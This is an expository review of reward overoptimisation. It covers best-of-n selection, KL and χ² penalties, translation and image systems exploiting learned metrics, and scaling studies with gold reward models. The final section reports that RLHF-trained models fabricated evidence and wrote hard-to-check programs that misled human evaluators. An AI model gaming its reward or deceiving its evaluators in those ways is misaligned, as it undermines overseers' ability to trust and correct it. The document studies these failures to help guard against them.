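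|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

The proxy score rises with every extra draw. Average quality peaks at four draws and is below its starting value from 19 draws on.

Reinforcement learning has the same result. Gans shows that if training maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original policy, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the total to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. In the example, the average quality is 0.78 with λ = 0.01 and 0.55 with λ = 0.005. As λ approaches zero, the probability of the poor response approaches 1 and the average quality falls towards 0.4.

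If developers use the best-fitting straight line to convert the proxy into a prediction of quality, the RMSE is 0.075, but the prediction for the poor response is 0.51 too high. For a policy that always gives this response, the formula multiplies the RMSE by √50, or about 7.1, which gives a limit of 0.53, so the error is close to the worst case.

Gans relates the example to Goodhart's law, usually stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this case the proxy was a good measure of the original policy's responses, and moderate optimisation helped. Only further optimisation did harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result for an abstract agent with a fixed, imperfect objective. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic outcomes, while limiting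 its capability by the right amount leads to valuable ones.

Errors on common responses are less dangerous than errors on rare ones because developers can find them before optimising. Wahi compares two proxies for the same five responses. The first greatly overrates the most common response, which is worthless, and has an RMSE of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selecting with it lowers quality almost at once, but any test on rated responses would have exposed the error. The second overrates two responses that together make up 4% of the total, and its RMSE is only 0.13. Selecting with it raises average quality from 0.31 to 0.68 at eight draws, then lowers it to 0.29 at 100.

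### When selection creates no overestimate

Selection is much safer if the model is calibrated separately for each prompt. Suppose the winner of a best-of-n selection has a score of s. The selection used nothing but the scores, so the winner is an ordinary draw from the responses that score s, and its expected rating is s. On average, then, the winners' ratings equal their scores. The highest of n scores is also at least as high, on average, as a single score. Writing m for the conditional mean rating,

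E_q[m] = E_q[ĥ] ≥ E_p[ĥ] = E_p[m]

Selecting responses with such a model cannot lower the average rating, however many responses the developers draw. Some selected responses will have ratings below their scores and others above, and the differences cancel out.

The scores in the bell-curve example were not calibrated, since a response that scored 2.0 points above average was only 1.6 points better than average. Moving every score a fifth of the way towards the prompt's average would calibrate them. The same response would win, but its score would no longer be too high. A squared-error fit with enough data makes this adjustment. Calibrating Gans's proxy, by contrast, would change the winner, because the poor response would get a score of 0.4.

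A model that is calibrated over all prompts together can still fail once its scores are optimised. Suppose two questions are equally common, and one calls for a brief answer and the other for a detailed one. The model can detect whether an answer is long, but not which question needs a long answer.

| | Share of answers to the question | Human rating | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer wanted, long answer given | 10% | 2 | 3.8 |
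| Brief answer wanted, short answer given | 90% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Detail wanted, long answer given | 90% | 4 | 3.8 |
| Detail wanted, short answer given | 10% | 1 | 2.8 |

Long answers have an average human rating of 3.8 and short ones 2.8. The model predicts these averages, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, with an RMSE of 0.6. But when the highest-scoring of 16 sampled answers is chosen, a long answer wins 81% of the time on the question that needs a brief one. The model's average score rises from 3.3 to 3.7, while the average human rating falls from 3.3 to 3.1.

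Training a policy can break the guarantee even when the model is calibrated for every prompt. The ideal result of training with a KL penalty preserves it, by the same argument as for best-of-n, because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on the response's score. But real training adjusts parameters that affect all responses at once, so it can change how common equally scored responses are relative to each other. The model in the earlier example gave a 2 to both correct dosage advice, rated 4, and confident but wrong advice, rated 0, because the two were equally common. If training makes the wrong advice nine times as common as the correct advice, the score is still 2 but the average rating is 0.4.

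Training can also lead the policy to produce responses it would almost never have produced before. Raters will have seen few or none of these, so nobody can check whether the scores are calibrated for them.

### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

An optimised policy causes trouble by moving away from the responses on which the score was accurate, so a natural remedy is to penalise that movement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how large the penalty should be. They call what designers want the true reward and assume that nobody can observe it directly. A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

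One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. An automated car trained on the proxy stops on the slip road and blocks it. Traffic on the motorway then flows faster, but the cars stuck behind the automated car never arrive.

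The definition doesn't limit how far the proxy may differ from the true reward in situations the base policy rarely reaches. The team notes that an earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy fits only a rescaled copy of the true reward. The new definition also covers models fitted by regression. If the mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε. For example, if the true ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27, an RMSE of 0.5 makes ε 0.155 and r at least 0.84.

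By this definition, overoptimisation can occur without reward hacking. In Gans's example, reward hacking begins at 19 draws. At 16 draws, quality is 0.762, well below the peak but above the base policy's 0.743.

The main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

ΔR / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ΔP / σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

ΔR and ΔP are the changes in average true and proxy reward from the base policy to the new one, σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² is the divergence of the new policy from the base policy. To prove the theorem, let Z and Z' be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The difference Z' − rZ then has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, its average under the new policy is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², and rearranging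 gives the theorem.

In Gans's example of three responses, a policy that always gives the good response has a χ² of 1.04, and its proxy reward is 0.97 standard deviations above the base policy's. The term to subtract is 0.49, so by the theorem the true reward must rise by at least (0.97 − 0.49) / 0.88 = 0.55 standard deviations. It actually rises by 1.00. A policy that always gives the poor response gains more proxy reward, 1.25 standard deviations, but its χ² is 49 and the term to subtract is 3.35. By the theorem, its true reward could fall by up to 2.4 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 2.2.

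Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose that training should maximise

average proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P √(1 − r²)

λ is 0.48 standard deviations of the proxy when the correlation is 0.88, and 0.87 when the correlation is 0.5. Under this objective, the good response scores well above the poor one, despite its lower proxy score.

The usual KL penalty also keeps the policy close to its starting point, but it only weakly penalises making rare responses much more likely. A response that has become 1,000 times as probable counts as log 1,000, or 6.9, in the average that defines KL, and as roughly 1,000 in the average that defines χ². Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this weak penalty lets policies drift into nonsensical text.

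Laidlaw and colleagues also use a penalty that compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action, called the occupancy measure, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions they would take in the same situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, but they differ when the effects of actions build up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement.

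### Experiments with the penalty

The team tested the penalties in five settings, training each policy with five random seeds. Besides the traffic and diabetes simulations, they used a pandemic simulation in which the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out political costs. The fourth setting was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The fifth was a language model. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better), with the traffic and diabetes figures in thousands.

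| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

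Optimised policies did worse than the base policy in all five settings without a penalty, but better in all five with the χ² penalty. The χ² penalty's advantage over the usual KL penalty was large for diabetes and tomato watering, where a policy's actions change the situations it faces later, and small for the language model. In the pandemic setting, the policy trained with the χ² penalty still fell far short of one trained on the true reward.

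The language-model test is the closest to how learned ratings are used, but also the least direct. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on comparisons. A larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, served as the true reward. It was not used for training, because enough optimisation could exploit it too. Separately, GPT-4o mini compared the trained policies' answers with those of the base policy. With the χ² penalty, the trained policy won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons in all five runs. With the KL penalty, the median was about 51.5%, but one run won only 12%. The χ² penalty therefore looks more dependable, although the typical gain over the base policy was modest with either penalty.

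The table gives the results for the best penalty strength in each case, which the team found by comparing true rewards. Developers who cannot observe the true reward cannot choose the strength this way. For the language model, a penalty about a third as strong as the best one lowered the true reward from 16.94 to 14.05 with the χ² penalty and from 16.81 to 12.73 with the KL penalty, both worse than the base policy.

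### What the guarantee depends on

The formula for λ requires the correlation between the proxy and a true reward that nobody observes, so it removes the need for tuning only in principle. In three of the four settings without a language model, the best strength for the χ² penalty was 0.2σ_P, the value the formula gives for a correlation of 0.98. A developer who believes the correlation is 0.95 when it is really 0.8 will set the penalty at about half the required strength.

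Ratings provide an estimate of r, but a sample can easily miss the rare responses that matter most. In Gans's example, a random sample of 100 responses has a 13% chance of missing the poor response. The correlation in such a sample is exactly 1, because only two kinds of response remain and the proxy ranks them correctly. The formula then sets the penalty to zero, and training can settle on the poor response. A guarantee based on ratings also does not cover errors that raters overlook.

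Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the uncertainty about the proxy. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation with it and calculate the worst one for each policy, which they then use in a form of robust training. With both rewards rescaled as in the proof, so that changes are in standard deviations, their lower limit on the improvement in true reward is

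r · ΔP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔP²)

This bound is tighter than the earlier theorem's. It guarantees a gain of 0.70 standard deviations, instead of 0.55, for the policy that always gives the good response. It gives a loss of 2.19 for the policy that always gives the poor response, which equals the actual loss. Liu and colleagues still have to choose a value for r, but they report that their policies' performance varied less than that of Laidlaw's method when the true correlation differed from that value.

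The base policy also has to be acceptable. The theorem compares the new policy with the base policy, so a policy that improves on one that gives bad medical advice may still give bad advice itself. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is close to the best possible policy, any policy whose lower limit is zero or higher must also be close to the best possible. However, for any correlation below 1, they construct a case in which some policy improves on the base policy in both proxy and true reward, yet the lower limit is never above zero. Optimising with the penalty is still safe in such a case, because the developer can fall back on the base policy, but the developer cannot use the theorem to confirm any gain.

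Finally, the new policy must not do anything that the base policy would never do. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation gives no information about the true reward for things the base policy never does, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad. Wahi notes that language models normally give every possible text a probability above zero, so they formally meet this condition. For long texts, however, the probability ratios can be enormous. If training doubles the probability of every word in a 100-word answer, the answer becomes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as probable. For a policy that mostly gives answers like this, the average error could in theory be about 10¹⁵ times the RMSE, so the formula sets no useful limit.

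## Experiments that optimised against a learned score

Machine translation offers the most direct evidence of what happens when developers optimise a system against a model of human ratings. Researchers have used the same few metrics both to train translation systems and to choose among an unchanged system's translations.

### Training a system to raise a metric

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, further trained ordinary translation systems, each to raise a single metric. Three of the metrics, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, are regression models of human scores. The other three, BLEU, BERTScore and BARTScore, use no human scores. For each source sentence, the system produced 12 candidate translations, the metric scored each against a human reference translation, and training moved probability towards the higher-scoring candidates. In its basic form, this method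 has no penalty for drifting away from the original system. The team trained systems to translate from English into German, Chinese and Finnish and from each of these into English, and kept the version of each system that scored highest on the metric used in training.

The table shows the results when that metric was BLEURT. The changes are percentages of each score's starting value, so a fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

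| Direction | Training steps to the highest BLEURT score | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% |
| English to German | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100% | −435.0% |

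For English to German, BLEU fell to zero. The test set had 3,003 sentences, and the system translated 689 of them as the same garbled German compliment about a hotel's location and helpful staff. It gave a nearly identical sentence 386 times. Both were unrelated to the source text, but BLEURT scored the hotel sentence at 0.87 when the reference was "123" and at 0.90 when the reference was the letter "a". Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a universal translation. The output's entropy, a measure of its variety, was 6.58 bits, as if the system had used about 96 different sentences equally often. The human references had an entropy of 11.55 bits, which is what 3,003 different sentences would give.

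The English–German system probably learned to produce the sentence from its parallel training texts, which contained many similar hotel reviews. The team suggests that BLEURT tolerated the sentence because some of BLEURT's training data came from the same kind of text. Metrics that aren't trained on human scores can have similar flaws. Training on BARTScore, which relies on a language model's probabilities, cut BLEU by at least 98% in five of the six directions, and one of those systems output "Mallorca!" over and over for many German sentences.

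Training on COMET did not collapse in this way. For English to German, COMET rose by 13.4% and BLEU fell by 14.8%. In the other directions, BLEU fell by 3% to 12%. UniTE usually rose along with COMET, but the two metrics build on the same pretrained language model and may miss the same errors. Yan and colleagues did not have people rate the translations, and they acknowledge that their method cannot detect a flaw common to all the metrics. COMET reached its highest score within 800 steps in every direction. It may be a sounder metric, or a longer run might have produced its equivalent of the hotel sentence. In the table, the damage grows with the number of steps. This could be because longer training changes the output more, or because runs last longer when the model has found a flaw to exploit and the score keeps rising.

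Two remedies worked. The first mixed the BLEURT objective with the ordinary training objective, which raises the probability of the reference translation. When BLEURT had 40% to 60% of the weight, scores on the word-matching metrics stayed level and scores on the learned metrics rose. The second averaged BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, and both pairings returned the entropy of the output to 11.55 bits.

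### Choosing among translations

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, also optimised for BLEURT, but without changing the translation system. For each source sentence they drew 1,000 translations. BLEURT needs a reference, so they treated each of the 1,000 in turn as if it were one:

score(h) = (1/1,000) × Σ BLEURT(h, y), summed over the 1,000 sampled translations y

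They kept the translation h with the highest average. Nine professional translators then marked the errors in the results, giving 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. The usual method, beam search, builds a translation word by word and keeps the few most probable versions at each step. The table gives the results for English to German.

| | Error points (lower is better) | BLEU | BLEURT, second version | Log-probability under the system |
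|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 |
| Selection with BLEURT, first version | 1.57 | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 |
| Selection with BLEURT, second version | 1.66 | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 |
| A human translation | 0.39 | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 |

Both versions of BLEURT chose translations with significantly fewer errors than beam search, except for German to English. In that direction, error points fell from 0.345 with beam search to 0.302 and 0.272, but Freitag and colleagues do not mark the differences as significant. Even beam search had fewer error points there than one of the human translations, which had 0.447.

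BLEU fell even though the translations improved, so a drop in BLEU is weak evidence of harm unless it is as complete as the one Yan and colleagues found. BLEURT's second version also seems to have overestimated the translations it selected. In the table, it scored them higher than the human translation, 79.0 against 75.6, although the translators found about four times as many error points in them. The selected translations were better than before, but their scores were no longer a reliable measure of their quality.

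Other selection experiments broadly agree. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tested selection from up to 200 candidates with several learned metrics, including COMET and BLEURT. In human assessments, the chosen translations were usually better than those of beam search, but the system with the highest learned score was not always the best. In *RMBR* (2022), three annotators ranked four translations of each of 500 sentences, and selection with COMET from 30 candidates did better than the other three methods. Amrhein and Sennrich's *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used selection to show that COMET is insensitive to errors in numbers and names.

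The two sets of experiments differ mainly in how far the output could move from the original system's. Selection can return only what the original system produced, and with 1,000 draws, best-of-n selection has a KL divergence from that system of at most log 1,000, or 6.9. The hotel sentence scored highly against almost any reference, so it would probably have won any selection that included it, but a working system would practically never produce it as a translation of a news story. The human translation in the table had an average log-probability of −38, so a policy that always gave exactly that translation would have a KL divergence of 38. A policy that always gave the hotel sentence would presumably have a higher one.

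Training has no such cap, because the updated system produces new candidates after each step, so increases in a sentence's probability can compound. A sentence whose probability doubled at each step would be about a million times as probable after 20 steps, and the English–German run lasted for 5,750 steps. Kreutzer and colleagues, who gained 1.1 BLEU points by training on a much weaker score, kept their system's sampling close to its usual output.

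### Newer metrics as rewards

A badly overrated output may lie close to what the system already does, so distance is not the whole explanation. In *Mending the Holes*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University used reinforcement learning to train LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to translate between many languages. The reward was Google's MetricX-24, used without reference translations. Its input is the source text and the translation, with no indication of which language the user asked for. The team first used the metric alone, then added two checks.

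| | Original model | MetricX alone | MetricX and language check | MetricX, language and word checks | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% | 0% |
| Average length in tokens | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 | 62 |
| BLEU, from seven test languages into others | 15.7 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 18.1 | |

In one example from the paper, the model should have translated an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. On MetricX's reward scale, which runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. A much smaller model learned to write its translation twice, and after training it did so in every case. MetricX can also accept a reference translation, which it receives joined to the other texts. According to the team, MetricX treats the second copy as a reference that the first copy matches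 perfectly.

Training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not prevent the failure. The original model already used the wrong language in 7.67% of cases, and raising that share to 92.43% requires a KL divergence of only about 2.1:

0.924 × log(0.924 / 0.077) + 0.076 × log(0.076 / 0.923) ≈ 2.1

This is a minimum, since other features of the output changed too, but it is far below the 6.9 that selection from 1,000 candidates allows. Selecting with MetricX might therefore have failed here as well, if MetricX does score wrong-language output as highly as the examples suggest. The risk depends on how far a system has to move to reach outputs that the score badly overrates, which was a long way for the hotel sentence but a short way for a translation into the wrong language.

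The two checks closed these gaps. A language-identification program gave any output in the wrong language the lowest reward, −25. A second program matched words in the translation to words in the source and rewarded translations that neither left things out nor added them. Without the word check, the output was too long and BLEU was lower, yet the score from the learned metric xCOMET was slightly higher than with both checks, 70.8 against 70.3. So xCOMET mostly failed to detect a fault that counting words would reveal. Annotators then compared the final model with the original. For translation from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the final model in 42% of cases and saw no difference in 34%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%.

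Models also seem able to exploit COMET. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that training a language model on COMET or its reference-free relative, CometKiwi, kept the learned score high while BLEU fell rapidly. The fall in BLEU alone would be weak evidence, but the researchers attribute it to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. They added BLEU to the reward.

Optimising against a metric also makes it less useful for measuring the result. *Mending the Holes* cites a 2025 study by Pombal and colleagues, which found that choosing translations with a metric can severely distort the scores that the same metric, or a related one, later gives them, so the scores agree less well with human judgement. Developers who train or select with one metric therefore need people, or at least an unrelated metric, to evaluate the outcome.

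### Image generators and predicted beauty

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a regression model that estimates how much people like a picture. It is a linear layer on top of CLIP, a network that converts images into lists of numbers, and its developers fitted it to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated pictures in those data were mostly artworks. The predictor's only input is the picture, so the score doesn't reflect whether the picture matches the user's request.

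In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used the predictor to train Stable Diffusion, which generates a picture from random noise by removing some of the noise in each of 50 steps. They treated each step as a decision and gave the reward only for the finished picture. The prompts came from a list of 45 common animals. For the prompt "wolf", the average predicted rating rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the predictor had scored 20,000 pictures during training.

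The pictures changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. Raters may well have liked the drawings, since they had given artworks the highest ratings, but Black and colleagues did not have people rate the new pictures. A user who wants a photograph of a wolf would be worse off. The change carried over to animals that were not in the training list and, to a lesser degree, to household objects. Black and colleagues looked through the successive versions of each generator and picked the last one before its pictures began to deteriorate, so their examples show the best stage of training. A person has to spot the decline by eye, because the predicted rating does not show it.

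*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) adjusted the generator by following the predictor's gradient, and the generator ended up producing only one kind of high-scoring image. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two results of overoptimisation: semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, and diversity collapse, in which the pictures become alike. Researchers usually detect semantic collapse with other learned scores, such as models that predict which picture people prefer for a given prompt. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) turns this into a general test by measuring how well a generator trained on one reward model scores on others.

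In a test with the roles reversed, Black and colleagues trained the generator on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and checked the results with the LAION predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the predicted aesthetic rating began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures, although the researchers did not consider the decline severe.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* blames deficiencies in the reward, while *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that the collapse is unavoidable whenever training simply maximises the expected reward. The second argument is convincing for the loss of variety. If one picture has the highest score for a prompt, the average score is highest when the generator always produces that picture, even if the predictor has no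 errors. People who rated the pictures one at a time would give every copy the same high rating, so the predictor could be fully consistent with its raters. But raters would presumably give low ratings to pictures that nobody can recognise, so a high score for one of those is an error in the predictor.

### A large reward model in place of the raters

People cannot rate enough outputs to measure quality throughout optimisation, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure the true result. As the KL divergence K from the original policy grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward at first rose in proportion to √K,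 then peaked and fell. The experiment established the standard picture of overoptimisation, but it did not produce a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a rule. Their theory assumes a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. The developers have M comparisons, and the new policy may have a KL divergence of at most K from the original one. The average gain in gold reward is then limited by

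gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two independent parts. The first concerns K and holds however good the data are. A standard inequality in information theory gives, for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For the second part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so on average the others are no better than the original policy's responses. The best possible policy therefore picks the best of about 2pM known responses, and the highest of that many draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

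More comparisons raise the second limit only slowly. If pM is 300, the limit is 3.6σ, and ten times as many comparisons raise it to 4.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which a policy achieves the same rate of growth, up to a constant factor. They recommend that developers increase the KL budget in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

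In their experiments, the gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts from one language model and grouped them into up to 300,000 pairs for the gold model to compare. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n selection with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

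For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are too close to separate at this size, although for the larger proxies the tests favoured √(log M). When random errors in the gold model's choices reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy marginally better. The data therefore clearly show steeply diminishing returns to more comparisons, but they support the exact formula less firmly. The fitted lines also had a free starting value, so they test the shape of the growth and not the size of the gain that the theory predicts.

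The experiment was an easier test than real training in two ways. The candidates always came from the same language model whose responses had trained the proxies, so a response like the hotel sentence could appear only if that model already produced it. The team also used the gold reward to choose the best n, much as Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty strengths. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to test.

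Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies to test whether a better objective could raise the peak gold reward. Their method assumes that the proxy's scores for each prompt may be wrong by up to a total amount δ. For each policy, it considers the error that would cause the most regret, which is the policy's shortfall from the best policy under the corrected scores. That error always falls on a high-scoring response to which the policy gives little probability. The method therefore spreads probability over several high-scoring responses, and spreads it more widely when δ is larger. Without any new feedback, it reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard reinforcement learning methods. A more cautious alternative, which guards against the lowest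 possible reward instead of the largest regret, reached only 0.79.

### What carries over to regression

Both scaling studies fitted their proxies to comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, and neither tested a regression model of ratings. The translation and image experiments used regression models (BLEURT, MetricX and the LAION predictor), and optimising against each of them eventually produced bad outputs with high scores, but these experiments do not provide a scaling curve.

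The upper limit in the theory of Aouad and colleagues should apply to ratings as well. Its first part never mentions the labels. Its second part depends only on which responses people judged, and not on whether they judged them singly or in pairs. M ratings cover at most M responses, so the limit becomes

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + pM)})

Rater noise reduces the gain from choosing the highest-rated response. If ratings and true scores are both normally distributed and each response has one rating with reliability ρ, the gain is √ρ times what noise-free ratings would give. The same factor limits a model's correlation with a single rating.

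Another part of the theory favours regression. To show that the limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals the expected gold reward of each response given the data. Such a proxy does not overstate the responses it favours, so the gain would level off under continued optimisation instead of falling. A squared-error fit aims at this kind of expected value, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss. But regression removes the eventual decline only where the fit is close to the expected rating. BLEURT was also trained to predict average human scores, yet it gave 0.87 to a hotel review as a translation of "123", because its training data did not constrain its predictions for such text.

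The square-root growth will carry over less well, because rating scales have a maximum. In HelpSteer2, the highest possible helpfulness rating is only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. For best-of-n selection, K is log n − (n − 1)/n, and with three draws the limit σ√(2K) is already 0.93 standard deviations. Beyond that point, the formula allows gains larger than the scale can record. A policy may still be improving in ways that people would notice, but a model fitted to a five-point scale has few examples from which to learn the difference between a very good response and an even better one, so further increases in the model's score are more likely to reflect its errors.

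## When accurate predictions of ratings still miss what people value

Even a model that exactly predicted the average human rating of every response, from any policy, would not correct the differences between those ratings and what people value.

Picking the response with the highest predicted rating magnifies the raters' mistakes just as it magnifies the model's. In Gans's example, the poor response made up 2% of the policy's output but won best-of-16 selection 28% of the time. If raters missed a confident falsehood that was equally common and rated it above all other answers, it would win just as often, even with a model that predicted every rating correctly.

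Nobody can directly measure what a response is worth to people, so experiments compare ordinary ratings with a more trustworthy judgement, such as a checked answer or the same person's opinion once they know the consequences.

### Confidence and correctness

Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing that an answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much this difference in effort affects ratings. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the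 request lowered it much less.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or authoritatively, and the researchers checked a sample of the texts. The crowd workers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them in the assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Some of that may be deserved, since a writer who knows the answer can state it firmly. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which may have influenced what they found. But a model fitted to these crowd workers' ratings would learn to penalise cautious texts for errors they did not contain.

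Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect after training two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of such arguments and one to general preferences between chatbot answers. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

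| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong outputs, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. The trained model fabricated evidence more convincingly and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

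The programming reward also predicted human verdicts well without thoroughly checking correctness. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people, while actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. Developers who wanted to predict the evaluators' verdicts as well as possible would therefore have preferred the simple tests to the full set.

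In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious flaws. The reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could not assess whether an answer was right. The program also cut the passages to 482 tokens for the model being trained, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. Without that information, a model can raise its reward only by sounding convincing. The researchers repeated the training with the general reward, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which had been the sign of reward hacking.

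This greatly weakens the case that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and its evidence about raters doesn't depend on how the answers were produced. The evaluators, unlike the reward models, had the passage, and they still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers the model gave after training. A regression model that matched those verdicts perfectly would have predicted approval for the same wrong answers.

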